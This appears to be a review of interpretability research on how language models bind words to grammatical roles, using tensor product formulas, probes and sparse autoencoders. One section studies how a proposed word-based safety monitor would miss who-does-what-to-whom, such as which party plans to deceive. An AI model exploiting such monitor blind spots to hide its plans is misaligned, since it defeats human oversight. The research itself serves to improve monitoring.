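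Some evidence that seems to favour the formula doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that the formula predicts analogies between states. For example, the state for "cats chase dogs", minus the state for "cats chase mice", plus the state for "owls chase mice", should equal the state for "owls chase dogs". But a sum of unrelated pair vectors predicts the same thing, since cats-as-subject and mice-as-object still cancel. Zhang and McCoy also show that a linear probe can work by unbinding. They built probes directly from a fitted formula, and these performed about as well as trained ones. A tensor product representation should therefore allow a linear probe to identify which noun is the subject, but other representations could allow this too.

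### Replacing a network's states with a formula

DISCOVER, which McCoy introduced in 2019 for recurrent networks and extended to language models with Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky in 2026, tests the formula more directly. A probe reads one property out of a state and ignores the rest, while DISCOVER tries to rebuild the whole state:

1. Choose a *role scheme*, a rule that gives each word in an input a role.
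2. Run the frozen network on many inputs and save its states.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the saved states.
4. For new inputs, compute the vector from the formula, put it in place of the network's own state, and let the rest of the network run.
5. Count how often the entire output is still correct. This is the *approximation accuracy*.

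The role scheme is the hypothesis under test. For "cats chase dogs", the main candidates assign these roles:

| Scheme | cats | chase | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Right to left | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st, and 3rd from end | 2nd, and 2nd from end | 3rd, and last |
| Neighbours | between start and "chase" | between "cats" and "dogs" | between "chase" and end |
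| Grammatical | subject | verb | object |
| Bag of words | present | present | present |

McCoy and colleagues first tried the method on small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They trained ten copies of each of four architectures on each task. The bidirectional scheme's approximation accuracy averaged 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations of architecture and task, and above 99% in all the others. Bag of words did badly in every combination, as expected, because the tasks depend on the order of the letters.

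Two comparisons show that good fits are not automatic. The neighbour scheme fitted worse than the bidirectional one in every case, despite having 729 possible roles to its 21, so extra parameters don't explain the good fits. And when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where input order is irrelevant, bag of words did fit reasonably well. The method can therefore indicate that a network makes little use of order.

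### Seven language models and the full stop

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues looked at the state of the full stop, the earliest token that can contain information about all the words. They used seven models with public weights: Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS (20 billion), Pythia (12 billion), Qwen3 (14 billion), OLMo 2 (13 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). For five layers of each, they trained a separate transformer to reproduce the preceding text from the full stop's state alone. They then gave that transformer vectors from the formula in place of the full stop's state.

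For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the separate transformer reproduced every test sentence, both from the real states and from the formula's vectors with subject, verb and object as the roles. For lists of three to five nouns, it typically reproduced more than 85% exactly from the real states, and it did about as well from the bidirectional formula's vectors.

The third kind of text was sentences with varied structure, such as passives and subordinate clauses. In these, a word's position in the string no longer matches its position in a dependency tree, so the researchers could compare the two. The bidirectional scheme did much better than the syntactic one, and it still did better when they trained the separate transformer to write out a parse instead of the sentence. So the state of the full stop does seem to consist of fillers in roles, but the roles are positions in the string,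 not grammatical ones. The simple sentences alone would not have shown this difference, because their subject is always the second word.

The formula's vectors also worked better than the real states they imitate. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the transformer reproduced 71% of the varied sentences from the real states and 96% from the formula's vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real states only approximate the symbolic structure that the formula implements cleanly. They favour Smolensky's position that neural networks are nearly, but not quite, symbol systems.

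This finding also exposes a weakness of the substitution test. DISCOVER receives the correct words and roles as input, and its fit averages out random variation. Suppose one entry of a state is 0.1 when "spy" is the subject and −0.1 when it is the object, plus random noise of around 1. The noise makes the role nearly unreadable in any single real state, but the fitted formula would produce 0.1 or −0.1 every time. High approximation accuracy therefore shows that the states follow the formula on average, but it can overstate how well an individual state records the roles.

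### Four domains in one model

The full-stop experiments have another gap, which is that a newly trained transformer does the reading. To see whether a language model itself can work from the formula's vectors, McCoy and colleagues replaced the states of the input tokens in all 25 layers they analysed in GPT-OSS, and left only the unchanging instructions and template text alone. The six tasks come from four domains:

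- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, in the form of syllogisms with four possible conclusions
- computer code, where the model predicts the result of a short Python function
- language, where the model turns a sentence into the passive, the present tense or a question.

The best role scheme uses task-specific roles and assumes that each token's state holds that token and all the earlier ones. Each role specifies two positions, that of the held token and that of the token whose state holds it. In "cats chase dogs", the state at "chase" would hold "cats" as the subject noun viewed from the verb, and the state at "dogs" would hold it as the subject noun viewed from the object. With this scheme, the average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's on every task. GPT-OSS was 76% correct on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the rest.

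Schemes in which a state holds only its own token did worse, so the states combine information about several words. Schemes based on word order alone also did worse, though the bidirectional one did reasonably well. In five of the six tasks the best scheme also had the most roles, which gives the formula more freedom. McCoy and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain its success, and the neighbour scheme's poor results on letters support their argument.

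### Moving an adjective from object to subject

If a state is a sum of filler–role pairs, one can change a single pair without changing the others. In the worked example, subtracting cats ⊗ subject and dogs ⊗ object from the first grid and adding dogs ⊗ subject and cats ⊗ object gives exactly the second grid. McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS's real states in this way, using the vectors they had fitted for each pair. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as object adjective and added the one for "polite" as subject adjective. The edit succeeds if the model then answers as though the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Because the rest of the state is unchanged, averaged noise is less of a concern in this test.

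| Edit in GPT-OSS | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Change which Python function the code calls | 95 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2 |

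The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%, so some others did considerably worse than these. When the researchers edited only the word's own states, changes of filler still worked almost as well, but changes of role succeeded much less often. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly in its own state, while its role is also spread over the states of other tokens. For passives and tense changes, edits that followed the structure of the sentence worked, while edits that followed only linear order mostly failed. Unlike the result for the full stop, this favours grammatical roles.

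### Pairs that the formula has never seen

These results do not yet rule out that the state uses an unrelated vector for each filler-role pair. A flexible enough formula could learn cats-as-subject and cats-as-object separately, and both the substitutions and the edits would still succeed. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. If "owls" never appears as a subject during the fit, the formula can only get owls-as-subject right by combining the filler vector for "owls" with the role vector for subject, both learned from other sentences.

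The chance level depends on n, the number of pairs in a test sentence that are new to the formula. A decoder that recognises all the words can put the familiar ones in their places and distribute the other n at random over the remaining places, which is right in 1 out of n! cases. With one new pair, the decoder is always right by elimination, so the test is uninformative. The chance level is 50% with two new pairs, about 17% with three and about 4% with four.

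Accuracy at the full stop was clearly above this level for larger numbers of new pairs in all seven language models. It also exceeded this level in five of GPT-OSS's six tasks (all but arithmetic) and in all the small networks except the transformer that interleaves letters. McCoy and colleagues checked the test on artificial models whose construction they knew. The formula generalised to new pairs in the models that combined fillers with roles systematically, but not in the others.

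The test withholds pairings only from the formula. The language model itself has probably seen "owls" as a subject in training. So the test shows that the states for familiar pairings are systematically related, but not how well the model handles a pairing it has never seen. Many earlier studies found that networks handle new pairings badly. For example, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues use a simple system that stores one vector per word to explain how both findings could be true. Training may arrange the vectors so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If "queen" had been missing from the training data, nothing in training would have placed its vector there.

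A good fit doesn't identify the scheme a network uses, because a bidirectional scheme can imitate a left-to-right one. Several other proposals for binding are special cases of the same formula, and DISCOVER can't tell them apart. The researchers also supply the roles, which is feasible for sentences from a template but much harder for ordinary text. The formula also fits less closely than the accuracies suggest. Zhang and McCoy used essentially the same method on simple sentences in three language models. They report that the formula captured over 60% of the variation in the full stop's states, but give no exact figure. The rest may be irrelevant to the sentence, or it may contain structure of another kind.

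### Tags for words that belong together

Some texts require a reader to bind two words to each other, rather than a word to a grammatical role. In "the cat is black and the dog is white", a reader has to link "cat" with "black" and "dog" with "white". In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose that a model attaches *binding identifiers* to such words, which are vectors that work like numbered tags. The states of "cat" and "black" would contain a matching pair of vectors for tag 0, and the states of "dog" and "white" a matching pair for tag 1.

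Experimenters can't observe a tag on its own, because every state also contains the word. They can only estimate tag 1 minus tag 0, by averaging the difference between the states of first-mentioned and second-mentioned words. Adding or subtracting this difference should change a word's tag. Feng and Steinhardt used such changes to test whether weighted sums of known tags also work as tags. They first gave both entities and both attributes the same tag, so that the model could no longer match entities to attributes, and then added new offsets to separate the pairs again.

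Binding identifiers are simpler than a tensor product representation because they add a tag to a word instead of multiplying. Addition is enough when each word has its own state. It would fail if one state had to hold all four words, since the sum of the words and tags would be the same whether the cat or the dog was black. McCoy and colleagues find several bound pairs within one state, which requires multiplication. The tags also carry less information than roles, because they mark that two words go together but not that one of them is the subject.

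Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt later built *propositional probes* on this work. As Dawlah and colleagues describe them, these probes find a subspace of the hidden states that carries information about binding, and use it to read out whole propositions, such as that the cat is black, instead of a list of the words present. The probes' designers search the full state for this subspace.

### Roles in the word-readable part of a state

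Some proposed safety monitors would read a model's unspoken thoughts from a small part of its states that translates directly into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) identify a direction in the hidden states for each token in the vocabulary. This is the direction that, averaged over many prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. The word-readable part of a state, its *J-space* component, is the closest approximation to the state that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, with non-negative weights.

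Such a monitor would probably show the same words for "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model". Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the word-readable part also records who does what to whom. They used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B-IT, with 600 of the four-sentence families described earlier, in which neither the noun nor its position reveals its role. The families cover several constructions, including passives and relative clauses.

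They compared probes on four sources: the full state, its word-readable part (16 directions), what remains after removing that part, and a random subspace of the same size. In the table, chance is 50%, and the ranges cover the three models.

| Source | Familiar nouns, last token (%) | New nouns, noun's own token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | 97.5–98.9 | 59.4–64.4 |
| State without the word-readable part | 94.9–98.4 | 60.3–62.6 |
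| Random subspace | 58.9–64.3 | 57.5–71.3 |
| Word-readable part | 57.3–58.7 | 51.0–52.4 |

The word-readable part did worse than a random subspace of the same size in every model, though on familiar nouns the difference was under two points in both Gemma models. Quadratic probes showed the same pattern. Almost all the information about roles in the state is outside the part that a word-based monitor would read.

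The near-perfect scores in the first column hold only for noun pairs that the probe was trained on. With a new pair, even the full state gave at most 64%, and at the last token it gave 28%, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this below-chance score to their probing setup. A tensor product representation would also make transfer difficult. In the worked example, the difference between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" is (cats − dogs) ⊗ (subject − object), which depends on the nouns. If other nouns differ in the opposite direction, a linear probe trained on cats and dogs will get their roles backwards. The weak transfer is therefore poor evidence against binding, but it does mean these probes didn't find a single "subject" direction that works for every noun.

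The steering experiment asked whether role directions affect the model's answers. After each sentence, the model completes "Who treated someone? Answer: The", and the researchers record the log-odds of one noun over the other. For one family, the values were:

| Sentence | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
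| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The doctor averages 8.56 as the one who treats and −1.69 as the one who receives treatment, a gap of 10.25. An edit that changes who is bound to which role should shrink this gap, whereas an edit that only makes the model more likely to say "doctor" raises all four values and leaves the gap unchanged. The *binding score* measures how much the gap shrinks. Dawlah and colleagues compared it with the score from equally strong edits in other directions, including the role direction of a noun that isn't in the sentence, such as "chef".

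In both Gemma models, pushing along the role direction moved the answers towards or away from the noun as intended, but the binding score didn't respond. In the larger Gemma, the strongest push moved the answers by 1.26 log-odds, but the score was −0.18, when binding would make it positive. The push for the absent noun gave −0.22. The other two models also showed no effect beyond the controls. So the directions influence which noun the model names, whatever its role in the sentence.

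This negative result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a check on the editing method failed. Exchanging "doctor" for "nurse" in the word-readable part should change the model's answer, but it shifted the probability of the other noun by less than half a percentage point in all three models. When Gurnee and colleagues made comparable exchanges at all token positions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new word reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. Dawlah and colleagues changed only one token in one layer. McCoy and colleagues found that role edits succeed much less often when they leave out the states of other tokens, which suggests that such a limited edit could have little effect even if the model does bind roles.

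In the last experiment, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions from the noun's state. They measured how much of the model's margin on the role question disappeared, and subtracted the proportional loss on a second question about which person matches a professional cue. What is left is the damage specific to binding:

| Model | Role accuracy before (%) | After (%) | Binding-specific loss | Same, random directions |
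|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 | 76.8 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3 | 73.6 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0 | 74.0 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Only the larger Gemma gives a clear positive result, which held with two other versions of the word directions. Dawlah and colleagues count the smaller Gemma as showing no specific damage, because accuracy on the comparison question also fell and the two questions already differed in difficulty. Since the measured loss is almost as large as in the larger model, these problems make the result uninterpretable rather than negative. Dawlah and colleagues also argue that the other null results are real because the positive case proves the design can detect binding, but it proves this for only one model. Removing the same number of directions might have less effect in Qwen for reasons unrelated to binding.

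The study is compatible with McCoy and colleagues' finding of bound roles, because they analysed whole states. Gurnee and colleagues found that the word-readable part accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the states, so the rest could still hold bound roles. A test for binding therefore has to specify which part of the state it covers.

### Predicting a phrase from its parts

An older approach ignores roles and tests how well a phrase's vector can be computed from the vectors of its parts. Andreas's *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019) turned this test into a general measure, and Liu and Neubig (2022) applied it to phrases in language models in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* The researcher chooses a simple rule g, fits it on some phrases, and measures the error ‖h(phrase) − g(h(part 1), h(part 2))‖² on others. A small error means the phrase's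 vector is close to a fixed function of its parts' vectors. DISCOVER does something similar, with the tensor product formula as the rule and the words as the parts.

As with probes, the result depends on how flexible g is, and the measure is informative only if g is restricted. Even then, a low error doesn't imply binding. If a state is the plain sum of its word vectors, g can be addition and the error is zero, even though "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector. The lookup table with one random vector per sentence has a large error on every new sentence, so the measure can rule out a table. It can rule out a bag of words only if the test includes sentences with swapped roles.

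Recent work on adjective–noun phrases uses the word "compositional" for a different test. Dhar and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether one phrase implies another. This shows that the answer can be decoded, but doesn't measure how the phrase's vector relates to its parts. The test cases are well chosen. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The third task compares the similarity of word vectors instead of training a probe, and includes words like "trenchcoat", which is a kind of coat, and "turncoat", which isn't.

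The probes and comparisons beat a random baseline in all twelve models, while the models' own answers varied widely. On the task with small elephants, five of the twelve models scored 33.33. A model that gives the same answer to every question would get this score if half the correct answers are "yes". The low scores may then reflect a bias towards one answer more than a failure to combine "small" with "elephant", so they are weak evidence about whether the states are built from parts.

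## Sparse features and the grammar they appear to encode

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, from unlabeled hidden states and rebuilds each state from a few of them. Unlike probes, it doesn't require researchers to name the properties they are looking for in advance, and unlike DISCOVER, it doesn't need a role scheme. Researchers look at the text that activates a feature and give it a description, such as "plural noun". Many features seem to match grammatical categories, but the grammar of a sentence also depends on which word fills which role, and a list of active features can leave that out.

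### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The *encoder* turns a hidden state h into a long list of activations z, one for each feature. The *decoder* turns that list back into an approximate state ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant vector b_d. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖².

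The dictionary has more features than the state has entries. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) points out that without a further constraint, the SAE could reserve one feature for each entry, which would copy the state perfectly but reveal nothing. Only a few features may therefore be active at once. Two common ways to enforce this are adding a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the activations, and *top-k*, which sets all but the k highest activations to zero.

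Suppose that hidden states have two entries and that the SAE has learned four features:

| Feature | Direction | Score for "dogs", [2, 1] | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun | [1, 0] | 2 | 2 |
| verb | [−1, 0] | −2 | 0 |
| plural | [0, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| past | [0, −1] | −1 | 0 |

The encoder takes the dot product of the state with each direction and drops the negative scores. The decoder computes 2 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [2, 1], which is the original state. The state for "chased", [−2, −1], activates "verb" and "past" instead. Four features fit into two dimensions because no word in this toy language is both a noun and a verb, or both plural and past.

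With k = 2, a top-k SAE gives the same result. A sparsity penalty shrinks the activations slightly. If λ is 0.4, the best activations for "dogs" are 1.8 and 0.8. The reconstruction error rises from 0 to 0.08, but the penalty falls from 1.2 to 1.04, so the total loss is lower. This shrinkage is one reason some newer designs separate the choice of features from the estimate of their strengths.

In practice, SAEs reconstruct states only approximately. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, and these explained 80% to 90% of the variance for nearly every component.

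### How a feature gets its description

The usual first step is to collect the words or passages that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. In Pythia-70M, one feature responds most to words like "balloons", "lamps" and "trucks", another to "men", "women" and "babies", and a third to "museums", "poems" and "saints". Each feature covers only some plural nouns and seems to combine number with a field of meaning, but someone who saw only one of these lists might label the feature "plural noun".

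In the second step, the experimenter intervenes by changing a feature's activation from z to z′ and adding the difference to the state along the feature's direction d, so that h′ = h + (z′ − z)d. This preserves the part of the state that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the toy example, switching off "plural" changes the state for "dogs" from [2, 1] to [2, 0]. If the model then continues "the dogs" with "sleeps" instead of "sleep", the feature can influence agreement.

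Describing a feature and intervening on it can give different answers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well. Interventions can also mislead. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value at the end of phrases like "the man that the dog sees". Its ordinary values, however, followed the grammatical number of "dog", not of "man", which is the subject of the next verb. The model therefore does not use the feature for the agreement that the intervention seemed to reveal. They concluded that a feature should also differ between the relevant contexts without intervention.

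Testing every feature this way takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect from a slope. If small increases in a feature raise the log-odds of "are" over "is" at a rate of 0.5 per unit, then lowering the feature by 2 should reduce them by about 1. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues used such estimates to map how features influence one another and the choice of verb. They called these maps *sparse feature circuits*. Later studies of grammar took much of their method from this work.

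Slope-based estimates can miss important features, because a large change to a feature may not have the effect that the slope predicts. Solinsky and Pakhomov used slopes to search for plural features in Pythia's first layer. They found three using phrases like "the man in the park", but only one using phrases like "the man that the dog", where the next verb agrees with "dog". When they set the other two features directly, those also had strong effects with the second type of phrase.

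### Number, gender and tense across languages

If a feature represents "plural" and not just a group of English words, it might also respond to plurals in other languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, using the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23, which was trained for 23 languages.

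1. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, with 250 million tokens of mostly English text.
2. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a linear probe on sentences from Universal Dependencies. The probe's input was the sum of the states of all the tokens.
3. They used a refined form of attribution patching to find the 32 features with the most influence on each probe.
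4. They compared these sets of 32 across languages.

The overlap, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in at least one set, reached 50%, which means two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The two models had similar overlaps, so a balanced training corpus doesn't seem necessary for shared features.

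Brinkmann and colleagues then switched off all features that appeared in the top sets of at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' performance fell to 61% on average. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop. This shows which features make a concept decodable by the probes, but not which ones the model relies on.

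To test the model's own behaviour, the researchers changed a single feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, trying, for example, to turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one or a singular into a plural. This often worked and rarely affected other concepts, but for some concepts it often failed. They had to tune the strength of the change for each language and concept, often far above the feature's natural range, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a strong effect on the probes had little effect on what the model wrote.

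These results are evidence for features that represent grammatical categories across languages, but they don't concern sentence structure. A probe on the sum of a sentence's token states can detect that the sentence contains a plural noun, but not whether that noun is the subject.

### How number gets from the noun to the verb

Subject-verb agreement is a better test, because the model has to find the right noun before it can choose the verb form. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced the whole process in Pythia-70M using pairs of sentence beginnings that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, such as "the dog that the woman sees" and "the dogs that the woman sees". They kept only features whose values differed clearly between the two versions. They measured the model's preference for singular or plural verbs by comparing its probabilities for 367 pairs of verb forms. They used this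 many because with only "is" and "are", a feature for the progressive could look like a feature for number.

They then exchanged a feature's values between the two versions and measured how far the preference moved. Suppose the preference for singular verbs is 2 after "dog" and −2 after "dogs". If removing the plural feature from "dogs" moves it from −2 to 0, it has gone half of the way, and the strength is 0.5. The table gives the strengths for the most influential number feature among each model's input vectors:

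| Beginning of sentence | Change | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 (2B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs in the park | Remove plural | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| | Add plural | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| The dogs that the woman sees | Remove plural | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| | Add plural | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| The man that the dogs | Remove plural | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| | Add plural | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

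All but one of the number features in the input vectors were active for plural nouns and inactive for singular ones. The exception was a singular feature in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, which linguists call a *privative* contrast. In Pythia and Gemma, removing a plural feature had the greater effect, which they take as support.

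An SAE could learn a plural feature but no singular one even if the model coded the two symmetrically. Suppose one entry of the state is 1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones. If the SAE's decoder bias b_d is 1 in that entry, it reconstructs singular nouns with no active feature, and plural nouns with a single feature of direction −1 and activation 2, since 1 − 2 = −1. If singular nouns are more common, this dictionary is sparser than one with separate singular and plural features, so training favours it.

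Another possible explanation for why removing a plural feature has more effect than adding one is that the model needs several plural features together before it chooses a plural verb. Pythia has eight plural features that matter for sentences like "the dogs that the woman sees". Removing any of the four strongest moves the preference more than halfway, but adding any one moves it by at most 0.21. Llama, where one feature dominates, doesn't show this asymmetry. But Gemma also has one dominant feature and does show it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

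Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia favours singular verbs by default and that a plural subject suppresses this preference. Information about the subject's number reaches the end of the phrase by one of two routes. Attention copies it there directly from the noun, or it first goes to the word right after the noun, such as "that". On the second route, the plural noun weakens a feature that would otherwise hold back plural verbs. They did not find any longer routes, even in longer sentences.

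This account explains how number reaches the verb, but not how the model finds the subject, which is the part that needs syntax. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find matching "subject" features in the query and key vectors, which determine where attention goes, but the SAEs they trained on those vectors were not useful. In the first two kinds of sentence, the subject is also the first noun, so the model could find it without a syntax tree.

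### What a list of active features leaves out

If an SAE has separate features for "cats", "dogs", "chase", "subject" and "object", and all five are active at the full stop, then the same features are active for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The activation strengths don't distinguish the two sentences either, because nothing connects the strength of "subject" with that of "cats".

A transformer has one state per token, though, so it also has one list of features per token. In the agreement experiments, the plural feature is active at "dogs", which connects plural to dogs. Attention can then relate two words by copying a feature from one token to another. Finding such relations requires following features across tokens, as circuit analysis does. Following features across tokens doesn't help when a single state summarises a whole sentence.

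Having a separate feature for each pairing, such as "cats as subject", would give the two sentences different lists. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections to this scheme still apply, and it would need a million features to cover 50,000 words and 20 roles. A code that combines words with roles would need only 50,020 vectors.

SAE training can merge a word and its grammatical role into one feature even when the model stores them separately. If "cats" has the direction [1, 0] and "subject" has [0, 1], the state for "cats" as a subject is [1, 1]. Two separate features reconstruct it with activations that add up to 2. One merged feature with the direction [0.71, 0.71] reconstructs it with an activation of 1.41 and takes only one of the k places in a top-k SAE. The dictionary's limited size makes merging less likely, so merged features should appear mostly for common combinations. Pythia's plural features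 for people, objects and the arts may have arisen this way, or the model itself may store number separately for different kinds of noun. The dictionary alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Features built from fillers and roles

A tensor product representation also produces paired features. In the worked example, unbinding the subject picks out the left-hand column of the code, which is [1, 0] for cats or [3, 1] for dogs. The dot product of that column with [1, −3] is 1 for cats and 3 − 3 = 0 for dogs. Both steps are linear, so one feature can combine them, and it is active only if cats are the subject.

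The same code also supports a feature for "cats" in any role. In both sentences, the right-hand column is [4, 1], and its dot product with [1, −3] is 4 − 3 = 1. So a dictionary might contain "cats as subject", plain "cats" or both, depending on how its training went, even though the model's code is the same. The kind of feature an SAE finds is therefore a poor guide to how the model combines words with roles.

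In August 2026, Zhang and McCoy showed that the general formula for a tensor product representation yields the weights of an SAE. They fitted the formula to states of three language models and three *embedding models*, which turn a text into a single vector, and built one feature for each pairing of a word with a role. All the sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, giving 159 pairings. They compared these features with those of two trained SAEs, an ordinary top-k SAE and one trained with the correct pairings as labels. They measured quality as the probability that a feature is more active in a sentence with the pairing than in one without it, so chance is 50%.

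| Model | Top-k SAE (%) | SAE trained with labels (%) | SAE built from the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 94.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 97.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| ModernBERT | 72.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

In all six models, the features from the formula matched the known pairings better than those of the top-k SAE. Their reconstructions explained 96% of the variance in the states on average, usually somewhat less than those of the trained SAEs. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the formula loses accuracy because it treats each pairing as either present or absent, while an SAE can give it any strength.

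The comparison shows that a code of fillers and roles is enough to explain why paired features appear. But, as with analogies and linear probes, a model with an unrelated vector for every pairing would also produce them. These sentences also cannot show whether the roles are grammatical or positional, because the subject is always the second word.

### Encoded linearly but not recoverable linearly

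A state can be a plain sum of concept vectors even though no linear probe can read the concepts back accurately. For example, a state with one entry could be x = a − b, where a and b are the strengths of two concepts and are never negative. If the two concepts almost never occur together, a state of 3 means a = 3 and a state of −2 means b = 2. ReLU recovers both, as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), but a linear decoder can't ignore negative values of x when it estimates a. Shi and colleagues report that every linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained in this case.

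*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions linear and non-linear methods need to recover concepts at the scale of a language model. With N concepts, of which k are active at a time, non-linear methods need roughly k ln(N/k) dimensions, and linear methods need roughly (k²/ln k) × ln(N/k). For a million concepts with 100 active, non-linear methods need 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions, and linear methods need about 20,000. A typical hidden state has 4,096 entries, which is enough for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

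Both formulas omit an unknown constant factor, so these figures are rough. In their simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that non-linear recovery began to work at about twice the size the first formula gives. That would raise the 920 to about 1,840, still well below 4,096. The figure for linear recovery applies to a single linear map that has to recover every combination of concepts. Many probes for one common property succeed in much smaller states.

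### New combinations of familiar concepts

A linear probe can be perfect on the combinations in its training data and still fail on a new one. Suppose that three concepts share two dimensions, with "plural" at [1, 0], "animal" at [0, 1] and "toy" at [−1, −1]. The training words are plural animals, such as "dogs", and singular toy animals, such as "teddy bear". A probe that calls a word plural if the first entry of its state exceeds 0.5 can get all of these right:

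- "dogs", with plural at 0.9 and animal at 0.7, has the state [0.9, 0.7].
- "teddy bear", with animal at 0.8 and toy at 0.5, has the state [−0.5, 0.3].
- "balls", a new combination with plural at 0.9 and toy at 0.6, has the state [0.3, −0.6].

The probe misclassifies "balls" as singular. But if at most two concepts can be present and none can be negative, only one combination fits [0.3, −0.6]. The second entry gives 0.6 for toy, and adding this to the first entry gives 0.9 for plural. Someone who knows the three directions can therefore recover the right answer without having seen this combination.

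*Sparse coding* solves a separate problem for each state, finding the few concepts in the dictionary that best account for it. An SAE's encoder does this in one step, which it learned from the combinations of concepts in its training data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the two on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, where the correct dictionary is known. One target concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. The task was to decide whether the target concept's strength was above 0.5. They also measured how well each method recovered all the concepts, by matching each concept with one learned feature and averaging the correlations.

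With the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. This *oracle* result shows that the states contain enough information to solve the task. With a learned dictionary, sparse coding was still more accurate than a linear probe at up to 500 concepts (92% versus 83%). The SAEs gave no consistent advantage over probing the original states.

With 100 concepts, 10 of them active, and states of 47 entries, sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached a correlation of 0.98 after 1,000 examples. Two kinds of SAE, including top-k, levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples, and a third kind got worse with more data.

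To find the cause, the researchers kept the SAEs' dictionaries and replaced their encoders with sparse coding. For most kinds of SAE, this hardly improved the recovery of concepts. The learned dictionary vectors had the right length but pointed in the wrong directions, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure to the dictionary. Top-k SAEs were an exception at small sizes. With 100 concepts, the top-k SAE's directions were nearly correct, and sparse coding with its dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87. With 5,000 concepts, it activated the right number of features, but only about 3% of them were the right ones.

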